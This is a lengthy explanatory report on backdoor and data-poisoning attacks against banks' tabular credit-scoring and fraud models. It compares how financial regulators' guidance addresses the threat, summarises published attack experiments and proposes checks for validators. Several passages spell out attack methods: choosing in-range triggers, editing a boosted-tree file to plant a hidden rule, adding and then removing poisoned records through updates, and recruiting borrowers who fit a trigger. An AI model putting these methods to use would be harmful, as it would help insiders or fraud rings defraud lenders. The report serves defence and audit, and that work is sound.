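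MAS came closer to addressing backdoors in its 2025 consultation, which named data poisoning as a risk for generative AI, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). A boosted-tree credit model is not generative AI, but anyone who can edit its training data can poison it in the same basic way. MAS's final guidelines list cybersecurity and testing among the controls for all kinds of AI. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency describes poisoning of training data as a common attack on AI systems, according to CMS's *Singapore’s Cyber Security Agency issues security guidelines for AI systems*. A validator at a Singaporean bank can therefore cite the Cyber Security Agency for the threat and MAS for the duty to manage AI risks, but would have to connect the two.

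The RBI's June draft doesn't use the word "poisoning" either. Its definition of model risk lists errors, misuse and models that become less suitable over time. But elsewhere the RBI asked lenders to test AI models under abnormal inputs, manipulation and adversarial conditions, so that these would not expose vulnerabilities. It also called for access controls against unauthorised modification. It asked for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, or equivalent testing, particularly for generative models and those that deal with customers.

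"Manipulation" could include a trigger, since an accomplice who uses one shapes the application to exploit the model. "Abnormal inputs" would not cover a trigger made of ordinary values, such as the home-repair loan. A lender that read the draft narrowly could test only negative incomes and missing ages and conclude that it had complied. It is also unclear how much of this language was kept. Mint reports that lenders must still assess risks from AI models' "behavioural characteristics" and add safeguards, but doesn't mention adversarial conditions.

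Supervisors have some reason to keep their guidance general. Respondents in Singapore strongly supported principles-based guidelines, and the RBI declined requests for uniform validation standards and templates. A list of attacks can also go out of date quickly. Still, one sentence about deliberately altered training data would give validators a reason to ask about it without telling them which test to run.

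### The EU AI Act: credit scoring and fraud detection

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies directly in every member state. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, whose uses are listed in an annex and include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores. This makes a model that scores people applying for car loans high-risk, but not one that scores only limited companies.

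The same entry in the annex excludes AI that detects financial fraud. The legislators were concerned that a bad credit score can shut a person out of housing, electricity or a phone contract, and that a biased model can do this to a whole group. Fraud detection mainly protects banks and their customers' money. Because of the exclusion, the Act's high-risk rules do not require vendors to protect fraud models from poisoning, even though these models are an obvious target for criminals who want fraud classified as legitimate.

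Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control certain AI-specific attacks. These include "data poisoning", which the Act describes as manipulation of the training data, "model poisoning", which is manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, and inputs designed to make a model err. The 50 altered loans are a clear case of data poisoning. A corrupted tabular foundation model is arguably a case of model poisoning, but the definition refers to components used in training, and banks can use such a model without training it further.

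Most of this duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, which for a vendor model is normally the vendor. The bank is the "deployer" and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use, monitoring the system and arranging human oversight. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, and a bank that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk model can become its provider. For example, a bank that retrains the model on its own loans in a way the vendor had not planned for might take on the poisoning duty.

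Credit-model vendors can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body, so a vendor whose employee planted a backdoor might unknowingly certify the poisoned model. Article 15's general aim of resilience against attack refers to "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that doesn't fit an employee with permission to edit the training data well. Its list of specific attacks has no such limit, so the article probably requires vendors to consider insiders too. The words "where appropriate" give vendors room to decide how much to do.

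The Act gives the bank only part of what it would need to check this work. The vendor must supply instructions that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it has tested and, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data, but it need not hand over the data or code. The authorities that enforce the Act, which for banks' systems are normally the national financial supervisors, can demand full technical documentation, access to the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. An EU supervisor could therefore obtain what amounts to development access to a credit model while the bank that relies on it has only scores.

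Vendors originally had to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, but an amending law in the Digital Omnibus package postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set new deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first applies to credit scoring and the second to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements took effect, unless someone later changed their design significantly. An old scorecard could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years.

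### EU rules on technology suppliers and capital models

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) partly makes up for the missing protection of fraud models. It has applied to EU financial firms since 17 January 2025 and covers their digital systems and the outside companies that supply them, without distinguishing between credit and fraud. A vendor that hosts a model and returns scores would normally be a technology supplier under DORA. A vendor that sells a model file once and provides no continuing service might not be, although the bank's duties for its own systems would still apply.

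Under DORA the bank remains fully responsible for what it outsources. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect the service. Lending would probably count as a critical or important function at a bank that decides most of its loans with one vendor's model. These are legal requirements, so an EU bank can cite them to a reluctant vendor.

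DORA also requires firms to record, test and approve changes to their systems, and the detailed rules under it call for testing suppliers' software before it goes live. At least every three years, selected large institutions must undergo penetration tests, in which hired experts attack their live systems. The testers might find that an outsider could replace the stored model file, but they would not normally check whether the model already had a backdoor. DORA does not mention training-data poisoning.

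The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The guide covers models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. The ECB expects a bank to be able to explain such a machine-learning model adequately and to show that better performance justifies the added complexity. A simpler model is easier to search for suspicious rules, but the ECB's aim is reliable capital figures, not the detection of sabotage.

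The guide explains how the ECB interprets the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which is binding, but the guide itself is not law. Under the regulation, if a vendor refuses access to a credit model's methodology or development data because they are proprietary, the bank must still satisfy its supervisor that it meets the documentation requirements. A bank that fails to do so might not get permission to use the model for capital purposes. Banks are also expected under EU law to use the model's ratings when approving loans, so the requirement can apply to models used to decide who gets credit. It does not apply to fraud models, or to credit models at banks that use the standard capital formulas.

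### Which regime comes nearest

The table compares the regimes on the four points that matter most to a bank with a vendor model.

| Regime | Binding? | What to validate | If the vendor withholds its workings | Poisoning or tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/23 | No | Relevance of data and assumptions; the bank's use of the model | Get enough information to validate that use | Not named |
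| Canada: E-23, from May 2027 | No | The model through its life, including third-party data | Manage under E-23 and B-10 | Apparently not named |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines, third-party part by October 2028 | No | Suitability for the intended use | Add controls, then limit, suspend or replace | Poisoning named in the draft, for generative AI |
| India: RBI guidance, no set date | No | Third-party models, in proportion to risk | Benchmarks, back-tests and stability tests | Manipulation named in the draft |
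| EU: AI Act, credit scoring from December 2027 | Yes | The vendor assesses its own compliance | The bank gets instructions; authorities can get data | Data and model poisoning named |
| EU: DORA | Yes | Suppliers' software and system changes | Audit rights for important functions | System security, but not poisoning |
| EU: ECB guide and capital rules | Guide no, rules yes | Capital models, including explainability | The bank must still satisfy its supervisor | Not named |

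The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a search for hidden triggers, but it does not explicitly require one. It is the only binding text in the table that names the attack, and Article 15 uses the word "detect". A vendor could still argue that it had taken appropriate measures by restricting who may edit the training data, logging every change and scanning for suspicious records, without ever testing the finished model for a backdoor.

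Among duties that fall on the bank itself, the tests for manipulation and adversarial conditions in the RBI's June draft come closest to covering backdoors. A lender would still have to decide on its own to test a combination of ordinary field values.

The AI Act may be most useful to banks as a guide to what to ask vendors. From December 2027, a vendor selling a new credit-scoring model in the EU should have material to show the authorities how it guards against poisoning. A bank can ask to see that material before it signs the contract, even if it is buying the same product in Toronto or Mumbai.

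## How does poisoned training data create a backdoor, and how well does it work on tabular models?

Training fits a model to the records it receives, including any that an attacker has planted. In published experiments on tabular data, attacks using planted records often had a success rate close to 100% and didn't change the model's accuracy on ordinary records, although they mostly failed on fraud models trained on vehicle insurance claims. The researchers could put the trigger into any field of a test record, which a real loan applicant has much less freedom to do.

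### How a model learns a trigger

Training looks for the model settings that make the total error on the training records as small as possible. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Tabdoor*, another version of the loan study cited earlier, and Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, write the objective for a poisoned dataset in essentially the same way:

θ* = arg min over θ of [ Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(F(x̂ⱼ; θ), ŷⱼ) ]

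- θ stands for the model's settings, such as the weights of a neural network or the splits and leaf values of boosted trees. θ* is the version that training settles on.
- F(x; θ) is the model's output for a record x.
- xᵢ and yᵢ are an honest record and its label. The first sum covers the n − m honest records.
- x̂ⱼ and ŷⱼ are a poisoned record, which carries the trigger, and its label, which is the target label. The second sum covers the m poisoned records, so the poisoning rate is m/n.
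- L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label.

The training program treats both sums alike. A common choice for L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome. In the earlier loan example, 50 of the 5,000 loans carried the home-repair trigger and the label "repaid". Suppose five honest loans have the same amount, purpose and term as those 50, and that four were repaid and one defaulted. If the model gives all 55 loans a default probability of 20%, their total loss is 13.7. At 2% the total is only 5.0, so training moves the prediction towards 2%. For the five honest loans alone, the same change would raise the loss from 2.5 to 4.0, so training without the poisoned records would not favour it.

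Boosted trees can make this change by adding a path for that one combination. Few other loans follow that path, so clean accuracy hardly changes.

The combination of three values has to be rare, even if each value is common. If 500 genuine loans shared the combination and 100 of them had defaulted, adding 50 planted loans recorded as repaid would lower the best-fitting default probability only from 20% to about 18%.

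### Choosing the values and the labels

The easiest trigger to learn is an *out-of-range trigger*, which uses a value that no genuine record contains. Pleiter and colleagues set a field to a value 10% beyond its range. They tested this on loans from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, on data about forest plots and particle collisions, and on an artificial dataset. Their main models were three transformers (neural networks that learn how a record's fields relate to each other) called TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer. The attacks also worked on XGBoost and on DeepFM, a neural network often used to predict clicks on adverts.

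Poisoning 3% of the training records with an out-of-range value in one field gave the attack a success rate of about 100% on all three transformers, even with the least effective field. With the most important fields, poisoning 0.5% was usually enough. The choice of field mattered a great deal at very low poisoning rates. On the particle data, FT-Transformer learned a trigger in one field from about 20 poisoned records but failed to learn one in another field from 20 times as many. Using two or three fields instead of one helped the attack only slightly.

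An out-of-range value looks odd to anyone who inspects the data, so the team also built an in-range trigger from the most common values of three important fields. It also reached an attack success rate of about 100%, but needed a poisoning rate of up to 3%. On the particle data, it needed up to 100 times as many poisoned records as the out-of-range trigger. On that dataset, the trigger values worked in nearly 90% of test records even without poisoning.

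The attacker must also decide whether to change labels. In the loan example, the attacker marked some defaulted loans as "repaid". In what researchers call a clean-label attack, the attacker instead puts the trigger only on records that already have the target label. The dishonest broker described earlier would have to use this method, because the broker could plant only loans that borrowers really repaid.

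Unaltered labels make the trigger harder to learn because the model can already partly predict repayment from the other fields. Pleiter and colleagues still got success rates above 90% in most of these tests, but they needed about twice the poisoning rate on the loan and particle data. On the forest data, TabNet needed about three times as many poisoned records, and the attack on SAINT never exceeded 75% success, even when every training record with the target label carried the trigger. These tests used out-of-range trigger values. A careful broker would want to combine unaltered labels with an in-range trigger, which should be harder still.

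### Categories and gaps as triggers

Loan tables also contain categories, such as the loan's purpose or the applicant's job. In their CatBack attack, Tajalli and colleagues convert each category into a number based on how often it occurs. They then calculate a single set of changes that pushes many records towards the target label, and convert the numbers back into valid categories.

This trigger is a fixed change to field values. It might raise one applicant's income from 31,000 to 33,000 and another's from 52,000 to 54,000. Every value stays within the range found in the data, and two triggered records may share no values. A validator who looks only for one repeated combination of values could therefore miss it.

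The CatBack paper reports tests on five datasets of census records, bank marketing, forest plots, particle collisions and credit card fraud. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. Against XGBoost, the success rate was about 99% on the census data and 94 to 95% on the marketing data. The published figure of 10% for SAINT on the marketing data looks like a misprint, since the same test gave 100% with 2% of the data poisoned.

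The attacker doesn't need to know which model the vendor will train. The researchers' method of calculating the trigger does not work on XGBoost, so they calculated it on TabNet and used it to poison XGBoost's training data. The attacker may not need all the data either. When the attacker had access to only a tenth of it and the poisoning rate was 2%, the attack on XGBoost succeeded 99.9% of the time on the card data, but only 83% on the much smaller marketing dataset.

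Tajalli and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's AutoML, a commercial service that prepares data and trains models automatically. With 2% of the records poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 97% to 100% across the five datasets. The platform gave no warning about the data or the finished models.

A missing value can also act as a trigger. Pleiter and colleagues describe earlier work on hospital records by Joe and colleagues, who in 2021 hid a trigger in 17 measurements taken hourly over 48 hours. It succeeded 97% of the time at a poisoning rate below 5%. In 2022 Joe's team used a neural network to design a trigger that imitated how values go missing from hospital records. Pleiter and colleagues doubt that this carries over easily to ordinary tables. Still, a loan applicant can easily leave optional fields blank, so a validator should not assume that a trigger uses only filled-in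 values.

### Where the attacks failed

The most surprising failure came when Tajalli and colleagues reran the in-range attack from *Tabdoor*. On the census data (about 33,000 records), it succeeded only 2 to 19% of the time, depending on the model, while CatBack succeeded 93 to nearly 100% of the time. On the marketing data, the older attack's success rate ranged from 24% with TabNet to 99% with XGBoost. All three researchers had also worked on *Tabdoor*, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure.

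They do not explain the gap. It may arise because the most common values of three census fields often occur together, so clean records with that combination outnumber the poisoned ones. A simpler attack that set fields to random in-range values succeeded 99.98% of the time against XGBoost on this dataset, so the model is not generally resistant.

Kühlem and colleagues used the same basic method on two kinds of insurance data, with a neural network and a boosted-tree model for each. The results were very different, which suggests that backdoors won't reach a 100% success rate in every setting.

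The health insurance models predicted how much a customer would claim, so a lower prediction could mean a lower premium. One of the patterns was an accountant in York with heart disease. When the researchers added a single false record with a low claim to about 11,000 training records, the prediction for an identical customer fell by half. They never needed more than 30 added records to establish any of their three patterns, and the models' overall error stayed about the same.

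Kühlem and colleagues tried to make vehicle insurance models classify fraudulent claims as legitimate by adding up to 1,000 false records to a training set of 12,335. When they added copies of one record, they usually needed at least 200 to change the classification of even that exact record. The main exception was a pattern with a misspelt car brand, "Mecedes", which occurred only three times in the training data. With this pattern, the neural network classified the copied record as legitimate after 40 additions, but the pattern needed more than 200 to work reliably on other claims.

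Copies are easy to notice, so the researchers also varied every field outside the pattern. None of the three patterns then worked on the boosted trees. One worked on the neural network, but not reliably, even with 1,000 added records.

Two training settings probably help explain why the fraud models were resistant. The boosted trees weighted each fraud record about 60 times as heavily as a legitimate one, and the neural network weighted it 16 times as heavily, so a poisoned record labelled "legitimate" counted for very little in training. Each final group in the trees also had to contain at least 170 records, so the trees could not easily form a separate rule for a small set of poisoned records.

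Kühlem and colleagues suggest related reasons, including that the models tend to flag many claims and that few rare categories strongly affect the answer. They also found that a much more complex boosted-tree model, with a minimum group size of 20, was far easier to attack. A bank can ask a vendor for these settings, but the study is too small to establish a safe value for any of them.

### What 99.95% accuracy can hide

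The CatBack results closest to a bank's work come from 284,807 card transactions, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. The dataset has no categorical fields, so it does not test CatBack's main innovation. The table shows the results, in percent, at a 1% poisoning rate.

| Model | Accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy, target "legitimate" | Attack success, target "legitimate" | Clean accuracy, target "fraud" | Attack success, target "fraud" |
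|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.95 | 99.96 | 99.87 | 99.96 | 99.93 |
| TabNet | 99.87 | 99.85 | 99.98 | 99.93 | 99.71 |
| SAINT | 99.94 | 99.95 | 99.87 | 99.95 | 99.90 |
| FT-Transformer | 99.95 | 99.95 | 99.86 | 99.95 | 99.99 |

A clean accuracy of 99.95% is only about 0.15 percentage points higher than a model would get by labeling every transaction legitimate. In 100,000 transactions with 200 frauds, 99.95% accuracy means 50 errors. If all 50 were missed frauds, the model would miss a quarter of the fraud. A further drop of 0.02 percentage points, as happened to TabNet with the target "legitimate", would add 20 errors, which could be a tenth of all frauds.

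The success rates for "legitimate" have a similar problem. Tajalli and colleagues do not say whether they excluded transactions that were already legitimate. If they included them, the attack would appear to succeed about 99.8% of the time even on a model with no backdoor. A validator would learn more by adding the trigger only to fraudulent transactions the model normally catches and counting how many get through.

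The results for the target "fraud" are more convincing. They show that the models learned the trigger, because a model that ignored it would rarely predict fraud. Most criminals want fraud to be classified as legitimate, though someone could use a "fraud" trigger to flood investigators with false alarms or get a particular customer's payments blocked. The AutoML test on card data also had "fraud" as the target, so its 100% success rate does not show that a fraudster could get a payment past Google's model.

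Accuracy on loans also depends on the mix of outcomes. In the LendingClub data, 78.5% of the loans were good, so approving everyone would be right 78.5% of the time. Pleiter and colleagues removed loans at random until the two outcomes were equally common, so their 66 to 67% accuracy compares with 50% for guessing. Kühlem and colleagues reported the share of frauds caught and the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, which are more useful than accuracy for fraud. Both stayed constant even after 1,000 false records, which is better evidence than accuracy that a poisoning attempt can leave ordinary performance unchanged.

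### How much is 1% of a lender's records?

A poisoning rate of 1% can mean thousands of records. Pleiter and colleagues trained on about 377,000 LendingClub loans, so 1% would be about 3,800 loans and 3% about 11,300. A broker who supplied 5% of a lender's loans would have to poison a fifth of them to reach 1% overall.

If the broker could not alter outcomes, borrowers would have to repay all 3,800 loans, which at 10,000 each come to 38 million in lending. The scheme would need thousands of borrowers, and a 48-month loan can take four years to produce its final outcome. By then the lender may have changed the fields or the model.

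An employee with permission to edit the training table could alter 3,800 records almost as easily as 38. Kühlem and colleagues conclude that attacks are comparatively easy for insiders, while the risk from outsiders seems fairly low for the internal insurance models they studied. For outsiders, getting false records into the training data is probably harder than designing the trigger.

The number of records an attacker can poison without being noticed also depends on which label the attacker gives them. In the card data, 1% is about 2,800 transactions, roughly five times the number of real frauds. Labelling them all "fraud" would raise the fraud rate from 0.2% to about 1.2%, or to about 2.2% if the attacker poisoned 2% of the data, as in the AutoML test. A bank that compared the training labels with its own count of confirmed frauds would probably notice. If the attacker labelled them "legitimate",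 they would be hard to spot among more than 280,000 other legitimate transactions.

However, a backdoor attack can succeed even when a low percentage of the training data is poisoned. TabNet learned an out-of-range trigger on the forest data from 37 poisoned records, or 0.01% of the training set, and some of the health-insurance attacks needed even fewer.

### Could an applicant set the trigger?

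For the in-range trigger on LendingClub loans, Pleiter and colleagues used the loan's grade, sub-grade and interest rate. K-Dense's *LendingClub OOT Default Prediction Report* (2026) describes the grade and sub-grade as LendingClub's own risk assessment and the interest rate as a price. Applicants don't fill in any of these fields, so the success rate of about 100% shows that the models can learn the trigger, but not that a borrower could use it.

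No loan had this exact combination of values, even though each value was the most common in its field. A lender normally sets the interest rate based on its risk assessment, so its systems might never produce the combination. To use the trigger, someone would have to change the record after the lender had assessed the loan.

The out-of-range trigger is even less realistic for an applicant to use. It used a grade beyond the top of LendingClub's scale and an interest rate of about 34%, above the highest rate in the data. Even in a field the applicant fills in, such as the loan amount, an online form would normally reject a value above the lender's maximum.

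The table shows how much control an applicant would usually have over different kinds of fields.

| Field | Who determines it | Could an accomplice match a trigger value? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, term, purpose | Applicant, within the lender's limits | Usually |
| Income, job, address | Applicant, often with checks by the lender | Sometimes, but a false value may be fraud |
| Credit score, past arrears | Credit bureau | Mainly by recruiting someone whose file already fits |
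| Monthly payment as a share of income | Lender's calculation | Sometimes, by adjusting the amount or term |
| Internal grade, interest rate | Lender | Hardly ever directly |

Credit history usually reaches a lender as a score from a credit bureau, according to *Economic insights into credit risk*, so the applicant cannot simply type in a better one. Calculated fields are easier to manipulate. Someone who earns 3,000 a month and needs monthly payments of exactly 20% of income can look for a loan amount and term that produce a payment of 600, but they must know how the lender calculates the field and whether it rounds the result.

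When Pleiter and colleagues changed only one field of a two-field trigger, the backdoor did not always activate fully. CatBack may be harder for a real applicant to use, because its trigger can change many fields and an applicant may control only some of them. The lender may also discard a trigger field before training. For example, Kühlem and colleagues' neural networks excluded categories that had little correlation with the outcome.

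In the public card-fraud dataset, 28 of the 30 fields are principal components, weighted mixtures of original fields that the publishers kept confidential. A fraudster can choose the amount and perhaps the time of a payment, but cannot enter a value for a principal component. They would have to find real transaction details that produced the right mixture, and many of the original fields may depend on the cardholder's history. The CatBack experiment instead changed the components directly.

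Kühlem and colleagues came closest to testing what a claimant could do when they built one of their vehicle-fraud patterns from the fields an attacker could most easily influence. This pattern failed completely against both the boosted trees and the neural network when they varied the rest of each added record.

An attacker can also choose people to fit the trigger. Kühlem and colleagues note that the attacker must already have a particular group of people or cases in mind when planting the records. Most people couldn't use a trigger based on a city, a job and an existing health condition, but anyone who already matched it could use it easily. A fraud ring could recruit borrowers whose credit files match its trigger.

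The home-repair trigger in the earlier example avoids most of these obstacles because applicants choose the amount, purpose and term themselves. None of the three studies tested an in-range loan trigger made only of fields that applicants choose, so its success rate on a real lender's model is unknown. A validator testing for triggers that an outsider could use should start with those fields. An insider who can edit the record just before scoring could use the other fields too.

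## Can a backdoor be added without poisoning the original training data?

Yes, an attacker can add a backdoor without touching the original training data, either by editing the finished model or by poisoning a later update. With a tabular foundation model, an attacker can also poison the example rows that the model reads when it makes a prediction. Researchers have demonstrated all three methods on public datasets, but none of those experiments used loan data.

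### A changed model file

The file of a boosted-tree model is essentially a list of tests and numbers, and anyone who can write to it can add a branch. Suppose a model starts with a score of −1.5 and adds the outputs of two trees. The first tree adds 0.7 if income is below 25,000 and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. The second adds 0.4 if the term is longer than 48 months and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. Someone then edits the second tree so that it also tests for home-repair loans of exactly 10,370.

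| Path through the second tree | Original value | Edited value | Training loans on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than 48 months | +0.4 | +0.4 | 1,900 |
| 48 months or less, any other amount or purpose | −0.2 | −0.2 | 3,100 |
| 48 months or less, exactly 10,370, home repair | −0.2 | −2.5 | 0 |

An applicant who earns 18,000 and asks for 10,370 over 48 months to buy a car gets a total of −1.0, which means a default probability of 27%. A bank with a 20% cut-off declines the loan. If the same applicant writes "home repair", the edited model gives a total of −3.3 and a default probability of about 4%.

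A home-repair loan of 10,370 is an in-range trigger because the amount and the purpose each appear in the training data. No training loan combines them, and the bank's test loans probably don't either. If so, the original and edited models give identical scores on every test loan. Poisoning the training data, by contrast, usually shifts a few ordinary scores slightly. The cryptography paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) has a similar goal, a backdoored model that generalises like the original and differs from it only on a sparse subset of inputs.

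The edit leaves traces in the file. Training splits a group of loans only when the split improves the fit, so it would not normally create an empty final group. A validator with development access can run the training loans through the trees and list the final groups that stay empty. A validator with only the model file can use the bank's own past applications instead, but will also list many harmless groups that contain only other lenders' customers. A value of −2.5 also stands out in a tree whose other values are −0.2 and 0.4. Not finding such a value is only weak evidence that the model is unedited, because an attacker could spread the change over many trees.

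### Is planting easier than finding?

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, studied how to plant rules in tree ensembles and how to extract them. Their rules, like the home-repair rule, assign a chosen label whenever certain fields fall within certain ranges. One planting method adds records and retrains the trees. The other edits the trees directly and makes each one at most two levels deeper.

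They experimented on random forests, in which the trees vote, so they had to alter just over half of the trees. Each altered tree can hold only part of the rule, so a reviewer who reads a single tree will not see the whole trigger. For example, one tree might respond to the amount and another to the purpose. A boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, so altering one tree can be enough, as in the example above.

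On six datasets, including flower measurements, handwritten digits and malware records, a single planted rule worked on every test record containing the trigger. Editing one tree directly took 18 seconds on the digits dataset, compared with 255 seconds for the retraining method. Pruning branches that don't improve accuracy on separate clean data, a common clean-up step, left most of the backdoors working.

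Huang and colleagues claim that planting a backdoor is computationally easier than finding one. Planting takes polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets bigger. They prove that their version of the search is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

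The claim is weaker for a real credit model because NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and the proof uses a forest built to encode a logic puzzle. The proof also lets the number of fields in the trigger grow with the size of the puzzle. If a validator assumes that a trigger uses at most three of 30 fields, there are 4,060 sets of three fields to check. If the trees divide each field into 50 ranges, that makes about 508 million combinations for each starting application, which is a large but feasible number for a computer to check. Deciding which results are suspicious is harder, because many ordinary changes, such as a higher income and a smaller loan, should turn a refusal into an approval.

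In another respect, finding a backdoor is harder for a bank than it was in the experiment, because a bank that suspects nothing has no set of records containing the trigger. The researchers gave their search 50 such records and 50 ordinary ones. The search recovered the directly edited rules precisely and the retrained ones less accurately.

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes EKiML, a public research tool with both abilities, so an attacker doesn't have to invent the method. A validator could use the same tool to plant a known rule in a test copy of a forest and see whether the bank's checks detect it.

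The search is also unnecessary if the bank kept the file it approved. The bank can compare that file with the one in use in seconds, and any difference needs an explanation. This doesn't work if the vendor has rebuilt the model, because most of the file may then differ for innocent reasons. Proving that two different models agree on every possible applicant can be very hard. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) shows that it is NP-hard even to verify that a single tree reproduces an ensemble on every input. If the vendor has only converted the file to a new format, the bank should ask for lists of the tests and values in both versions and compare the lists.

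### An update after approval

An attacker who did not poison the original training data can poison the records that the vendor adds in a later update. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add records to a trained boosted-tree model, or remove them, without retraining it from scratch. The method checks whether each split in the existing trees is still among the best available and, if it isn't, rebuilds the branch below it. It then recalculates the values at the ends of the trees. The number of trees stays the same.

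The researchers used a backdoor to check that the program learned and forgot records. They trained a clean model, added records with a trigger, and later removed those records. The table shows the results in percent.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy: before | After adding | After removing | Attack success: before | After adding | After removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits (digits) | 96.21 | 95.94 | 95.82 | 8.91 | 100 | 9.69 |
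| Pendigits (digits) | 96.11 | 96.48 | 96.51 | 3.97 | 100 | 5.55 |
| Letter (letters) | 93.90 | 93.62 | 93.78 | 1.38 | 100 | 3.48 |
| Covtype (forest plots) | 78.40 | 78.38 | 78.38 | 47.83 | 100 | 51.71 |

On the forest data, the trigger already produced the target label for almost half of the test records before anyone poisoned the model, so the update accounts for only about half of the final success rate. On the other three datasets, the update accounts for nearly all of the success rate. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points on every dataset and rose on one. The one-point revalidation threshold discussed earlier would have missed all four updates.

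Lin and colleagues timed updates on their credit dataset, though they did not test a backdoor on it. Adding 105 records to a model trained on 105,000 took a quarter of a second. At that speed, a vendor could update a model daily, or more often than any validation team could review it.

The removal results suggest that if a bank knows which records are poisoned, the vendor may be able to repair the model without rebuilding it. They also suggest that a backdoor could be temporary. Someone with access to the updates could add poisoned records in March, let accomplices borrow in April and remove the records in May. A validator who examined the January and June versions would see no sign of the backdoor, because both would appear clean.

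Approval of version one is therefore little evidence that version two has no backdoor. Even if the validator checked every path in the first version, the second may contain new ones. The validator can reuse some of the earlier work, such as the review of the model's purpose, its fields and the lender's definition of default, but has to repeat the search for hidden rules.

An update gives the validator two models to compare and a known set of new records, neither of which was available for the first version. With development access, the validator can start by examining the added records, which are usually far fewer than the original training data. If the vendor recorded the settings and any random choices, the validator can also repeat the update from the approved version and check that the result matches the delivered file.

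If the bank has both model files, or can get scores from both versions, it can score the same recent applications with each. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applications are for loans of 10,000 over 48 months for home repairs. If their default probabilities fall from about 20% to about 2% while most others barely move, the validator has a strong lead. This comparison would not reveal the rule for exactly 10,370, because no ordinary application matches it.

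A bank that can see only the current model's scores should keep a set of old applications and resubmit them regularly. If a score changes when everything else about the request is the same, the vendor has changed something. Unchanged scores don't prove the model is unchanged.

### Poisoned example rows

A tabular foundation model can acquire a backdoor without any change to its file. Anyone who can write to its table of example rows, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", can immediately influence the model's answers.

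Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The models had to separate harmless network traffic from attacks. The researchers gave each model 2,000 example rows, some with an added trigger and the label "harmless". They then added the same trigger to malicious test records and counted how many the models classified as harmless.

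With only 10 of the 2,000 rows poisoned, the attack success rate on the first dataset was 95.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% for TabICL. On the second dataset, it was 100% for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% for TabICL. On the first dataset, both models reached 100% with 40 or more poisoned rows, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 99.8% even with a fifth of the rows poisoned.

The attack success rate against XGBoost was zero, but the researchers had trained that model only on clean rows. The result shows that the trigger doesn't fool every model by itself, but it is no evidence that boosted trees resist poisoning. In the CatBack experiments, which trained XGBoost on poisoned records, the attack usually worked.

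The results may not carry over to lending either. The researchers chose an extreme trigger that set the selected fields to 10 standard deviations above their average. If loan terms averaged 45 months with a standard deviation of 12, the trigger would be a term of 165 months, which most application forms for personal loans would reject. The models also classified more than 99% of ordinary traffic correctly, while loan default is much harder to predict. A trigger within the normal range of loan values might need many more than 10 rows.

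When the researchers gave a fifth of the rows in the first dataset wrong labels but no trigger, TabICL's accuracy fell to about 88%, a drop that ordinary monitoring could catch. They also let an attacker choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include, favouring those most similar to the opposite class. This did not systematically reduce accuracy, but they tested only one way of choosing rows.

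### Poisoning one chosen case

A person who wants only one loan approved doesn't need a backdoor. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) added mislabeled exact copies of a test record to the model's table of labeled examples. Across 30 datasets, one copy reversed an average of 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%, respectively. Correctly labeled copies reversed almost none.

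One of the 30 datasets concerned credit, and it was harder to attack. One copy reversed 3% of TabICL's correct predictions and 15% of TabPFN's, while three copies reversed 90% and 73%. On card fraud, three copies reversed every correct prediction. However, 25 of the 30 chosen transactions were legitimate, so this result mostly shows that an attacker could get legitimate payments flagged.

This is the targeted poisoning that NIST separates from backdoors. Performance on other records hardly changes. The attacker must know the case in advance and copy all its fields, whereas a backdoor also works for accomplices recruited later. The attack works on conventional models as well as foundation models. When Alparslan trained conventional models on a table with one poisoned copy, a random forest reversed 99% of its correct predictions and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, reversed 52%.

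The two attacks also need different checks. Before each prediction, a bank can look for an example row identical to the new application. This check found every poisoned copy in the experiment and falsely flagged about 2% of ordinary test records. It would miss a copy with one field slightly changed, and usually a backdoor too, because a backdoor's poisoned rows share only the trigger with the new application.

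### Is the example table part of the model?

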